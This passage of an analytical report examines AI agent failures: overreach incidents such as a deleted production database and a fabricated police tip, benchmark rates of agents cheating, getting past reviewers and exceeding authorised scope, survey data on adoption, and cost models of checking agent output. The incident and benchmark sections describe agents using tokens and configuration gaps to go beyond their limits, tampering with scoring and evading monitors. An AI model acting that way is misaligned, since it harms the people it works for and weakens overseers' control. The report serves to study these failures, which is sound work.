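It is less clear whether the agent *knowingly* exceeded its limits. Crane quotes no rule against using a token found in a file. The agent cited a rule on destructive actions, but that rule concerns commands to git, a program that tracks versions of code, not the deletion of storage volumes. A human contractor would probably have understood that both steps needed permission. An agent may not infer this limit, so a deployer who wants it respected has to state it or, better, enforce it in software.

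METR's catalogue also defines severity differently. It grades an incident by how much oversight it would take to catch or stop the agent, from routine checks to an active investigation, rather than by the loss to the user. An agent that deletes a company's database with an unprotected token could therefore rank below one that disables a monitor and harms nobody. This scale is suited to assessing whether people can keep control of agents, but a deployer who wants to know how much damage a failure could do needs incidents graded by loss.

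### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was taking part in an automated test at Anthropic in which it had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

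Anthropic disclosed the incident in a report on 9 October. The company had told the model not to log in anywhere, open accounts, give out personal data, make purchases or send anything that could cause damage, but it had not banned filling in and sending forms in general. The model failed by inventing evidence and sending it to a working police department, but it did not clearly work around a limit, because its instructions allowed it to submit a form. Companies that write instructions for agents face the same difficulty, because they can't list every action that a sensible person would avoid.

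Anthropic is the only source for the text of the instructions and the course of the test. The police confirmed the date and said that the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission. The tip did little harm, but Anthropic noticed it too late to have prevented any.

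Other incidents in Anthropic's report fit the definition of overreach better. According to Bot Mutiny, Claude models bypassed restrictions to reach data that a website charged for, and exploited software flaws on outside servers. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that a model also submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

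### How often agents overreach

Several organisations have tried to measure overreach. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. It keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them.

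In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports cheating rates ranging from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Such large differences between models from one developer suggest that frequent cheating by agents is avoidable.

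Gray Swan counts crossing a boundary as cheating, but also tampering with the software that scores a task and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a file of about 9 gigabytes that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. This resembles the PocketOS case on a smaller scale, except that the agent also failed silently.

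In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then designed its own test, which gives a model a difficult or impossible security task and records whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. Tested without the safeguards that customers get, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

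A second OpenAI test, closer to ordinary office work, uses computer tasks that the company picked because they tend to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI's safety documentation says the company looks for problems such as unauthorised transactions, data loss, excessive access and circumvention of controls in such settings. Astra's misbehaviour rate was 2.4%, against 22.0% for Sol and 11.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In a third test, OpenAI had an automatic reviewer refuse an action that the agent needed for its task. Astra never tried to get round the refusal, even when the reviewer was easy to evade and the task was otherwise impossible. Sol tried in 0.29% of cases.

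### Why the rates are not comparable

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol (48%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) do not show which model overreaches less, because the tests count different events under different conditions.

| Source | What it counts | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Cheating of any kind | Ordinary tasks in 25 private scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8% |
| OpenAI, security test | Going beyond the authorised target | Difficult or impossible tasks, safeguards off | Sol 48%, Astra 0% |
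| OpenAI, computer-use test | Unsafe actions on a computer | Tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour | Sol 22.0%, Astra 2.4% |
| Anthropic's October report | Incidents it found | Evaluations and internal use | Several incidents |

An agent has little reason to overreach on a task it can finish honestly, so a test made of impossible tasks should produce a much higher rate of overreach than a week of ordinary work. Safeguards also affect the rate. Sol's rate on the computer-use test fell from 22.0% to 4.3% when OpenAI's automatic reviewer was switched on. A deployer would need to know which rate applies to the product it is buying.

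The choice of denominator can make an even larger difference. If an agent gets round a restriction once in every hundred runs, and each run consists of a hundred outputs, its rate is 1% per run but 0.01% per output. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of safety documentation that Anthropic published in April 2026, reports both kinds of rate. In one set of coding tests, Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS incident, took destructive actions in 40 to 48% of runs. The testers had written the beginning of the model's output and let it continue, which can push a model towards a bad action. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of outputs. The two figures measure different behaviour, but readers who saw only the first would think the danger much greater than readers who saw only the second.

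Detection also varies. The UK's AI Security Institute counts a run as cheating when a model leaves the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule, and uses an automatic monitor to find these runs. The institute treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. Anthropic's October report lists the incidents the company found, so an organisation that searches more thoroughly could report more incidents even if its model is safer.

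Another reason for caution about OpenAI's 0% result is that the company built the test around a known failure of its own agents and could then work on that failure before releasing the next model.

OpenAI's ranking did not carry over to simulations with safeguards off, where AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found more unauthorised activity by Astra than by Sol. Both results can be correct if Astra stays within limits in some situations and exceeds them in others. A single rate of overreach for a model would then be as misleading as a single accuracy score. The most useful comparisons are between models on the same test, but even these may not hold on another test.

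### Whether overreach is a reliability problem

Some of this behaviour looks like an ordinary reliability problem, in which the agent works towards the user's goal but goes about it badly. Anthropic took a similar position after reviewing incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during security exercises. It called the actions misaligned, meaning that they departed from what the company intended. But it stressed that the models kept trying to solve the assigned exercise, never tried to hide evidence, and in some cases tried to stop the task. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack.

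One of Anthropic's follow-up experiments is evidence that these incidents were not merely mistakes. Researchers edited the record of a run to make it clearer that the model, Claude Mythos 5, was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. Clearer information should have stopped a model that was only mistaken, so the result in this case points to overreach. It suggests that the model gave too much weight to finishing the exercise and too little to the harm.

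The PocketOS agent was trying to repair a credential problem in software it had been told to work on, and nothing in the accounts points to a motive of its own. This differs from what Anthropic calls *agentic misalignment*, in which a model pursues its own motivation against the user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human colleague.

Rabanser and colleagues leave an agent's goals out of their framework. They warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that its user does not share. The framework's measures of compliance and harm severity would show which rules an overreaching agent broke, but not why it broke them.

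The cause matters for predicting how better models will behave. A more capable agent should make fewer mistakes about what a command will delete, but it should also be better at finding ways past a limit. Overreach therefore may not decline as agents become more capable, and whether it does depends on how developers train them. The large differences on Gray Swan's tracker are consistent with this but don't prove it.

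The cause of overreach also affects how a deployer should estimate risk. If an agent overreaches mostly when it is blocked, the overall rate depends on how often it is blocked. Suppose an agent overreaches in 48% of the tasks where it is blocked and in none of the others. If it is blocked in 1% of tasks, it overreaches in about 0.5% of all tasks. If the company then tightens permissions without adjusting the agent's work, the agent might be blocked in 10% of tasks and overreach in nearly 5%. The tighter permissions might stop most of those attempts, but the company's past record would no longer be a good guide to how often they occur.

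Independent errors are easier to guard against than an agent that searches for a way through. If two checks each miss 1% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, only one error in 10,000 gets past both. That calculation doesn't apply to an agent that tries another route after each refusal. With 50 possible routes, each with a 1% chance of being open, the agent has about a 40% chance of finding at least one open route. PocketOS's token was such a route. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports similar behaviour in a review of the company's recent internal evaluations. Where Anthropic's isolation software was in use, no model broke through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources, but models did use gaps that staff had left in the configuration.

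After an incident, investigators need to know what the agent believed when it acted in order to tell a mistake from overreach. A statement written afterwards, like the one Crane obtained, is poor evidence of that. The reasoning a model writes before it acts is better evidence, though it may become harder to use. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that asked the models to evade monitoring, partly because Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps.

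## What wide adoption shows about failures in use

Benchmarks and individual incidents show how agents can fail, but not how often they fail in ordinary work. By late 2026, agents do enough of that work for companies to estimate the rate from their own experience. So far the public has seen only surveys of executives and collections of reported incidents, neither of which gives a failure rate.

### How many businesses and people use agents

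Official statistics count the use of AI in general. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. TechInformed, citing a working paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, puts the figure at just over 21% for the second quarter. Comparisons with earlier years are risky because the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), it used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about AI in any business function.

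Most businesses are small, so these percentages understate how many people work with AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, which tracks a random sample of US employees, reports for August 2026 that 16% used AI at work daily, 32% at least a few times a week, and 53% at least a few times a year.

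None of these figures distinguishes agents that issue refunds from chatbots that draft emails. In the Census paper, 66% of the firms that used AI used it only to help people with their tasks. So AI took over tasks from people at no more than about a third of these firms, or about 6% of all US firms, and some of that AI will not have been agents.

Most figures specific to agents come from surveys that companies commissioned, and most cover large organisations. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) describes a poll by the accounting and consulting firm EY of 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Of these, 91% used agents, and 85% of those users said some of their systems worked without real-time human involvement. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports on a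 survey by the software company SAS of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries, nearly 90% of whom said agents played some part in their organisation's decisions.

Most large companies now seem to use agents somewhere, but other results suggest that this use is often limited. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) cites a study of 500 large companies by Infosys, an IT services company, and HfS Research. Only 16% had deployed agents across the whole company, and almost 60% said that even their most advanced agents did simple, rule-based tasks.

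Adoption is lower among individuals. In EY's *AI could increasingly take over decision‑making from humans* (2026), a survey of more than 18,000 people, 16% had used AI that acted for them without human intervention. About one in ten used AI to handle purchases, fill shopping carts or carry out routine banking.

Unreliability is also the worry AI users mention most often. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*, Huang and colleagues (2026) invited everyone with an account on the company's Claude.ai service to an interview conducted by a version of Claude. In one week of December 2025, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic asked 81000 people what they want from AI* reports that 27% raised unreliability and invented facts, ahead of job losses and loss of human autonomy, at 22% each. People voiced 2.3 worries on average, so the 27% includes everyone who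 mentioned unreliability, whether or not it was their main worry. The participants were Claude users who chose to talk to Claude, and they were discussing AI as a whole. The result is therefore limited evidence about agents in particular, but it does show that the complaint is common among people who use the technology.

### How scale makes rare failures common

Suppose that 100,000 people each run an agent ten times a day, and that one run in 10,000 fails badly. That makes a million runs and about 100 bad failures a day, or 36,500 failures a year. Each user makes only 3,650 runs a year, so about seven in ten will see no bad failures in that time. Most users can therefore honestly report that they have had no bad failures, even if newspapers report a new case every day.

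The number of failures can also rise while agents improve. If use grows tenfold and developers cut the failure rate to a fifth of what it was, daily failures double from 100 to 200. Failures may also cluster, because many deployers run the same few models, and a faulty update can produce the same error at thousands of companies on one day.

Wide adoption changes who sets agents up as well as the number of runs. A programmer can usually understand a command before approving it, but an office manager who connects an agent to the company's email and accounting software may have little idea what the agent can now reach. In EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), technology leaders reported that 52% of AI projects in individual departments ran without formal approval or oversight. This is evidence of loose control, but only indirect evidence of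 inexperience. Expertise doesn't remove the problem, as the PocketOS case showed.

Agents also use systems designed for people. Website designers can rely on a person to read a warning and hesitate before clicking a confirmation button, and the designers of a police tip form assume that few visitors will make up a sighting for no reason. When staff issue wrong refunds one at a time, their colleagues have a chance to notice, but an agent can issue hundreds before anyone looks.

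As more companies use agents, agents increasingly act on each other's output. One agent might read the amount on an invoice, a second approve it and a third pay it. If the first misreads $1,500 as $15,000, nothing in the number it passes on shows the error. Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the IT company Cognizant, told Business Standard that agents interacting with each other could set off unintended and risky behaviour. There is little evidence so far on how often this happens.

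### What executives report

EY's *Trust in Agentic AI* is the most detailed survey of companies on agent failures. In July and August 2026, EY and the research firm Oxford Economics questioned 1,754 senior leaders at organisations in 25 countries. All the organisations already used agents and had annual revenue or budgets of at least $250 million, or $1 billion in the largest markets. 99% of respondents reported at least one agent problem or near miss in the previous twelve months that required someone to intervene or put things right.

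A near miss is an error that did no harm, perhaps because an employee stopped it, so the question counts cases where oversight worked as well as cases where it failed. GameBusiness.jp's *AIエージェントの問題やニアミス、99％の組織が経験* (2026) also reports answers to narrower questions, and the share of organizations falls quickly as the questions narrow.

| What the organisation reported | Share of all 1,754 |
|---|---|
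| Any agent problem or near miss | 99% |
| An incorrect action | 69% |
| A problem with possible consequences, such as exposed data | 53% |
| An agent that reached, or tried to reach, data or tools outside its scope | 33% |
| An incorrect action that took effect and needed correcting | about 25% |

The second and last rows are calculated from EY's figures, in which 1,204 leaders reported an incorrect action and 37% of them said at least one had taken effect. The 33% includes attempts that the organisation blocked. EY did not ask how serious the problems were, so the 25% could include a mistyped calendar entry and a lost database.

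Even if the 99% is accurate, the agents could still be very reliable. If an organisation has an average of m problems a year, occurring at random, its chance of having at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−m), which reaches 99% when m is only 4.6. At 1,000 agent runs a day, that is one problem in about 80,000 runs. The real rate may be far higher, but asking whether an organisation has had at least one problem doesn't measure it. An earlier EY survey had a similar flaw. Reuters' *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* (2025) reported that, according to 975 executives, nearly every large company that had introduced AI had made some initial loss.

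The respondents may also not have known the answers to the incident questions. Only 26% of the organisations continuously monitored most or all of their agents and could produce a log of what each one did, so the rest were answering partly from memory or hearsay. The answers may also depend on who filled in the form, since 46% of chief executives said they could stop an agent immediately, compared with 67% of other top executives.

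*The cost of AI failure*, an October report by Britain's national standards body, BSI, had as its main finding that 75% of organisations had experienced an AI failure in the past year. BSI's *Human by Design* (2026) repeats this finding. BSI polled 1,287 business leaders in nine markets. The question covered all AI, so the result can't be read as a figure for agents.

*AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a September poll of 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in Europe and the Gulf. Four in five said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the past year. Nordqvist notes that these are executives' reports and not an independent audit. The survey also measures escalation, so a company that takes small incidents to its board would look worse than one that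 hides large ones.

The most alarmingly worded finding comes from a survey for Dataiku, a software company. More than half of UK firms say an AI agent has "gone rogue" and affected their business or customers, according to Cawley (2026) in *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*. The term has no settled meaning, so one manager might use it for an agent that broke into another system and another for an agent that sent an email too early. Sample size also matters. Digitalisation World's *UK CIOs grapple with AI Agent control* describes an earlier Dataiku poll of 600 chief information officers that included only 75 from the UK, and a random sample that small has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

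| Sponsor | What respondents reported | Share | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY | Agent problem or near miss | 99% | Advice on AI and its controls |
| IBM | AI incident that reached senior leaders | 80% | AI systems and software to govern them |
| BSI | AI failure | 75% | Certification to an AI management standard |
| Dataiku | Agent that "went rogue", with an effect on the business or customers | Over half | Software to build and oversee AI |

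Every sponsor in the table gains if executives worry about AI failures. BSI's *Businesses ‘sleepwalking’ into AI governance crisis as confidence outpaces preparedness* mentions that BSI published the first AI management standard and now certifies businesses to it. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), which announces the firm's survey, puts the benefit of better controls in its title. This doesn't make the numbers false, and EY acknowledges that the link with savings is a correlation and that more successful companies may invest more in controls. But sponsors choose which questions to ask, and all four asked broad ones.

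### What incident collections record

Incident collections at least describe particular events. The AI Incident Database, a public archive built largely from news reports, added 179 incidents between August and October 2026 (Mills, 2026, *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*). That is about two a day for the whole world and every kind of AI. The largest category was agents that acted on outside systems without authorisation.

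Mills also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute logged 19 unsanctioned actions across five major AI developers in 2026. Mills first counts the deletion of PocketOS's database among the 19, but later attributes that record to the AI Incident Database instead. The second version is more plausible because the deletion happened at a customer, not a developer.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* is the most relevant to failures in ordinary use. It collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera is a data security company whose products include Agent Guardian, which is meant to control agents, so it too has a commercial interest in the subject.

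These counts can't be turned into failure rates. The number of reported incidents R depends on three quantities:

R = N × f × s,

where N is the number of runs, f is the share of runs that fail and s is the share of failures that somebody reports. Nobody outside the companies involved knows N. If Cyera's 188 cases came from a million runs, agents caused damage about once in 5,300 runs. If they came from a billion, it was once in 5.3 million. A rise in reports is just as hard to interpret. Should reports double while use triples, the failure rate has fallen by a third, provided that people report the same share of failures as before.

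That share is probably low and certainly uneven. A silent failure never enters a database, because the deployer doesn't know about it. A company that notices a loss has good reasons to keep quiet, and many companies have no means of recording one. Mills reports that 47% of the businesses in BSI's October poll had a formal process for managing AI incidents. According to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *BSI warns of AI governance crisis*, 29% had one a year earlier, and 32% had a process for logging problems with AI tools. In an ISACA survey covered by TechRadar's *Over half of UK businesses have no idea*, only 42% said they could explain an AI failure to their leadership or to regulators.

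Dramatic cases, by contrast, attract news coverage. When an agent destroys a company's database in nine seconds, several collections may record it, so adding their totals would count it more than once. Ten thousand slightly wrong invoices might cost more in total but never make the news. Some collections also include events in which nothing went wrong. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to sort news stories about AI. Its entry *European Companies Face AI Governance Gaps Amid Rapid Adoption* (2026) classes a story about weak oversight as an "AI hazard", while noting that the story reported no actual harm. The label is defensible because the OECD uses "hazard" for possible future harm, but counting every entry as a failure would be wrong.

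### Whether failures are few relative to use

The same record can be read much more favourably. Two new incidents a day is very few for a technology that about half of US employees use at work. Companies also keep using agents after seeing them fail. In EY's survey, 41% of organisations let agents make or approve important business decisions, 21% let them start financial transactions and 19% let them sign contracts.

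US businesses are also adopting AI about as fast as they expected. At the end of 2025, slightly over 20% expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21% were. In Gallup's May 2026 results, 65% of employees at organisations with AI said it had improved their productivity, while 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. People who use these tools every day see more of their errors than any database records, and their continued use is evidence that the benefits outweigh the losses they notice.

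Companies would probably not keep expanding the work they give agents if it often led to severe, visible damage, so wide adoption is evidence that such damage is uncommon in that work. But EY surveyed only organisations that use agents, so any that gave up after a serious failure were not in the sample. Continued use also shows only that a tool has been worth using so far, which would be true of an agent that causes disasters rarely and hasn't caused one yet.

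More fundamentally, the low incident count partly reflects caution. Companies in the Infosys study kept their agents on simple tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Most firms in the Census data used AI only to assist people, who can catch errors before they take effect. In EY's survey, 55% named agents' reliability or judgement among their three main barriers to adoption. The low count suggests that these limits help, but it is weak evidence of what will happen when companies remove the human reviewer or widen the agent's access.

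### What data would settle the question

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of runs as well as the number of failures, which is why it helps that California's self-driving records include the miles driven. For agents, a useful measure would be the number of tool calls that change something, broken down by type of action and by whether a person approved it first. The total loss from failures, including the cost of repairs, would have to be reported with it. At present, the developers and software companies that run agents can count tool calls but seldom learn what an error cost, while deployers know only the costs they notice and often keep no full log.

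Some studies, such as Tang and colleagues' count of breakdowns in coding sessions, already report failures out of a known total, but that count left out any breakdowns that users did not raise. Only random checks of apparently successful runs can show how many failures were missed. Suppose a company records 50 failures in 100,000 runs, then has people examine 1,000 of the remaining runs in detail and finds that 10 of them also failed. The true total would be about 1,050 failures, of which the company had recorded less than 5%.

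The favourable reading would be right if such checks found few hidden failures, and if losses per million actions stayed level or fell as companies gave agents more authority. The low incident counts would have been misleading if the checks found many times the reported number of failures, or if losses per action grew as agents worked with less supervision.

Random checks can't measure the rarest disasters, because they would have to cover millions of runs. The only practical evidence about failures that rare is a complete record of severe losses from companies that also disclose how many runs they made. None of the surveys or incident collections comes close to providing this.

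## The cost of errors weighed against the cost of checking

Companies can't look up how often agents fail, but they still have to decide which work to give them and how closely to check it. The argument that unreliability limits the value of even a very capable agent has three premises:

1. Giving work to an agent saves labour.
2. It also creates new costs. Someone has to check the output and redo whatever is wrong, and errors that nobody catches cause losses.
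3. If nobody can tell which outputs are wrong, the deployer has to check all of them or accept the losses. Checking then costs about the same however rarely the agent errs.

If all three are true, an agent can keep improving for years while its deployer still pays a person to read everything it produces. The first two are hard to dispute. The third is true of only some work, and how much it matters depends on how much harm an error does.

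### A formula for the cost of delegating

Most of the formula comes from Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, a worker can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI. Delegating costs whatever the AI costs to run, plus the effort of checking its output, plus the cost of redoing the task by hand if the worker finds an error. The model treats undetected errors separately, as a loss to the worker and the employer when a task fails. Adding that loss to the other costs gives the expected cost of a delegated task:

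A + V + (1 − p) × f × R + (1 − p) × (1 − f) × L

Here A is the cost of running the agent, V the cost of a check, p the agent's accuracy, f the share of its errors that the check catches, R the cost of redoing the task, and L the loss from an uncaught error.

Suppose a person charges $50 for a task and an agent does it for $2 with 95% accuracy. A $10 check catches 90% of the agent's errors, and each missed error costs $1,000. Without checks, the agent costs $2 + 0.05 × $1,000, or $52 per task. With checks, the average cost is $19.25 per task, made up of $2 for the agent, $10 for the check, $2.25 for the person to redo tasks with detected errors, and $5 for missed errors.

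People make mistakes too, so the table assumes that a person gets 1% of these tasks wrong and that the same $10 check would catch 90% of those errors.

| Who does the task | Cost if a missed error loses $1,000 | Cost if a missed error loses $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, no check | $52 | $1,002 |
| Agent, with check | $19.25 | $114.25 |
| Person, no check | $60 | $250 |
| Person, with check | $61.45 | $80.45 |

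When an error causes a $1,000 loss, even the unchecked agent is cheaper than the person, although it makes five times as many errors. At $20,000, a checked person is cheaper than the checked agent, which costs less than half as much as an unchecked person. A company with that much at stake would probably check its employees' work too, so the agent's saving over an unchecked person is a weak reason to delegate.

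The formula assumes that whoever redoes a task gets it right. Huang and colleagues allow the second attempt to fail too. A 1% failure rate on second attempts would add 45 cents to the checked agent's cost at the lower loss and $9 at the higher one.

L is the hardest number to estimate, because a few severe errors can account for most of it. According to notes by the podcast Justified Posteriors on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, 2.7% of the tasks on which AI lost to a human professional involved a "catastrophic error", such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. The models tested are now old, but the figure can serve as an example. If a catastrophic error costs $20,000 and any other error costs $100, the average loss is $637, and catastrophic errors account for about 85% of it. A company that estimated L from a few dozen ordinary mistakes would probably put it near $100.

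### Why a better agent may still need checking

A check pays for itself when its cost is less than the loss it prevents:

V < (1 − p) × f × (L − R)

If an error would cause a $20,000 loss, a $10 check is worthwhile until the agent's accuracy exceeds 99.94%, or about one error in 1,800 tasks. Below that threshold, improving accuracy saves a lot at first and then very little. The cost of a checked task falls from $114.25 at 95% accuracy to $32.45 at 99% and $14.05 at 99.9%, of which $10 is the check. Making the agent flawless would save only another $2.05 per task if the deployer kept checking.

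The third premise therefore limits how much a capable agent can save, but doesn't make it worthless. A deployer that checks everything can save at most $38 on the $50 task. If the check costs $40 because it takes nearly as long as the work, as it might for a legal brief in which someone has to read every citation, the deployer can save at most $8.

Knowing where an agent's errors are can save more than reducing their number. If all the errors fell in the tenth of outputs where the agent stated the least confidence, a person could check only those, and the average cost of checking would fall from $10 per task to $1. At 95% accuracy and a $1,000 loss per missed error, the total cost per task would fall from $19.25 to $10.25. Cutting errors by four-fifths while still checking every output would lower it only to $13.45.

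Reviewers can also learn where to look for errors, though this may be getting harder. Mollick tried Anthropic's newest model in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) and found that it still fell well behind people in parts of many tasks. These gaps were no longer simple errors or invented facts, which made them harder to describe. A reviewer can check a document for made-up citations more easily than for weak judgement.

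### How many errors people catch

The example depends heavily on the assumption that a reviewer catches 90% of errors. At a $1,000 loss, the $10 check pays for itself only if the reviewer catches at least 21% of errors.

Huang and colleagues estimate the share for one doctor using Collab-CXR, a collection of diagnoses by 33 clinicians covering 324 patient cases. It records how long each diagnosis took with and without the AI's output. Clinicians waited at least two weeks between conditions, which reduced the chance that they would remember a case. A deployer needs this comparison of diagnosis times because the time with AI includes the time spent reviewing its output.

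The researchers worked through 38 cases for one clinician and counted a diagnosis as correct only if it matched the experts' answer on all 14 conditions.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average time, with the clinician alone as 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 44.7% | 100 |
| AI alone | 36.8% | close to 0 |
| Clinician with AI | 39.5% | 68 |

The clinician worked about a third faster with the AI but was less accurate. The researchers infer from these figures that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors and spent about nine-tenths of the AI-assisted time checking. If the reviewer in the $50 example caught only 9% of errors, a checked task would cost about $58 at a loss of $1,000 per error, and the company would do better to skip the $10 check.

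The 9% estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a difference of one case. Out of 38 cases, the clinician with AI was right in 15 and the AI alone in 14. The model also assumes that the clinician left the diagnosis to the AI and then checked it, but a doctor who sees an AI's opinion may still read the image independently. Huang and colleagues present the calculation to show how to fit their model to data, not to test the model. Still, it is a reason not to assume that an expert who looks at an agent's work will catch most of the errors.

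Earlier experiments also suggest that people tend to rely more on AI advice when a task is hard and unpredictable, even where the AI is less accurate, and that they check less closely under time pressure or mental strain. Reviewers may therefore catch the smallest share of errors on the tasks where the agent makes the most. They can also become less attentive after repeated approvals.

Some work has no agreed standard to check against. The notes by Justified Posteriors report that human graders on GDPval agreed only about 70% of the time on which of two pieces of work was better. A company can pay to have a report's arithmetic checked and get a definite answer, but two managers may disagree about whether the report is good.

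### Why the best choice changes suddenly

In Huang and colleagues' model, the worker chooses how often to delegate and how much effort to put into checking. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns. In one version, the share of errors caught is 1 − e^(−αs), where s is effort and α is the worker's skill at checking. For any given level of checking, the worker's gain or loss from delegating is proportional to the share of tasks delegated, so the worker does best to delegate every task if delegating brings a gain and none if it brings a loss.

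This leaves three choices: do the work by hand, delegate and check, or delegate and trust the result. The paper's main theorem describes how a small difference in a worker's skill can change the choice. The same reasoning applies to small changes in the AI's accuracy, and the dollar example has thresholds of this kind.

| Loss from a missed error | Cheapest to use a person | Cheapest to use the agent and check | Cheapest to trust the agent |
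|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | below 67% accuracy | 67% to 98.8% | above 98.8% |
| $20,000 | below 96.7% accuracy | 96.7% to 99.94% | above 99.94% |

The number of uncaught errors jumps at these thresholds, but the deployer's costs don't, since checking and not checking cost the same there. Just below 98.8% accuracy, at a $1,000 loss, the deployer checks every output and misses one error in about 850 tasks. Just above it, the deployer stops checking and one task in 85 has an uncaught error, so customers have to deal with ten times as many errors even though the agent is slightly more accurate.

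If the deployer pays for those errors, this is still the cheapest arrangement. Problems arise when the person who decides bears only part of the loss, which is the case Huang and colleagues focus on. In their illustrative settings, a worker succeeds at 75% of tasks, and the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. Suppose a worker who is poor at checking has to spend 1.4 units of effort to do a task by hand. If the AI succeeds 64% of the time, the worker would lose 14 × 0.11, or 1.54 units, by delegating. That is more than the effort saved, so the worker does the task by hand. If the AI improves to 66%, the loss falls to 1.26 units and the worker delegates everything without checking, so the improvement in the AI lowers the success rate from 75% to 66%.

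Greater skill at checking can have the same perverse effect. A worker who gets slightly better at spotting errors may start delegating to AI while still missing too many errors for the employer to benefit. Both results can occur even when workers are diligent and judge the AI accurately, though overestimating it makes the problem worse.

Employers can respond by paying workers directly for checking, where they can observe it. In the model, this leads more workers to check what they delegate. A company can create the same mismatch with its customers if it saves money by checking less while the customers bear the losses, so liability rules affect how much companies check.

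These results assume ideal workers who weigh every cost correctly, so real workplaces will follow them less closely. The sharp switch also depends on the gain from delegating being proportional to the amount delegated. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows with the square of that amount, some workers do best by delegating only part of their work.

### How much autonomy is best when errors spread

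Errors can create costs by spreading. A person who approves invoices may catch a wrong price, but a chain of agents may pass it on. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls this a cascade, a failure that starts in one part of a system and spreads to others through the links between them. It treats where to place human approval as an economic question.

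A simple model shows how spreading errors affect that placement. Let a be the share of actions that take effect without review, c the cost of reviewing one action, and h the average harm from an unreviewed action if its errors stay where they are. Suppose that errors do more damage when more of the surrounding actions are also unreviewed, so the harm per unreviewed action grows to h × (1 + σa), where σ measures how strongly errors spread. The average cost per action is then

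c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + σa).

If errors don't spread, σ is 0 and the answer is again all or nothing: review everything if h exceeds c, and otherwise nothing. If they do spread, the cost is lowest at

a = (c/h − 1) / (2σ),

or at 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range. When harm is 0.3 of the review cost and σ is 1.5, the best share is (3.33 − 1)/3, or about 78% of actions unreviewed. Because errors spread, the deployer should review about a fifth of actions even though a single unreviewed action does less expected harm than a review costs.

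The best share is very sensitive to the estimate of harm, as the following figures for σ = 1.5 show.

| Harm per unreviewed action (review cost = 1) | Best share unreviewed | Cost at that share | Cost with no review | Cost with full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 78% | 0.73 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.92 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |

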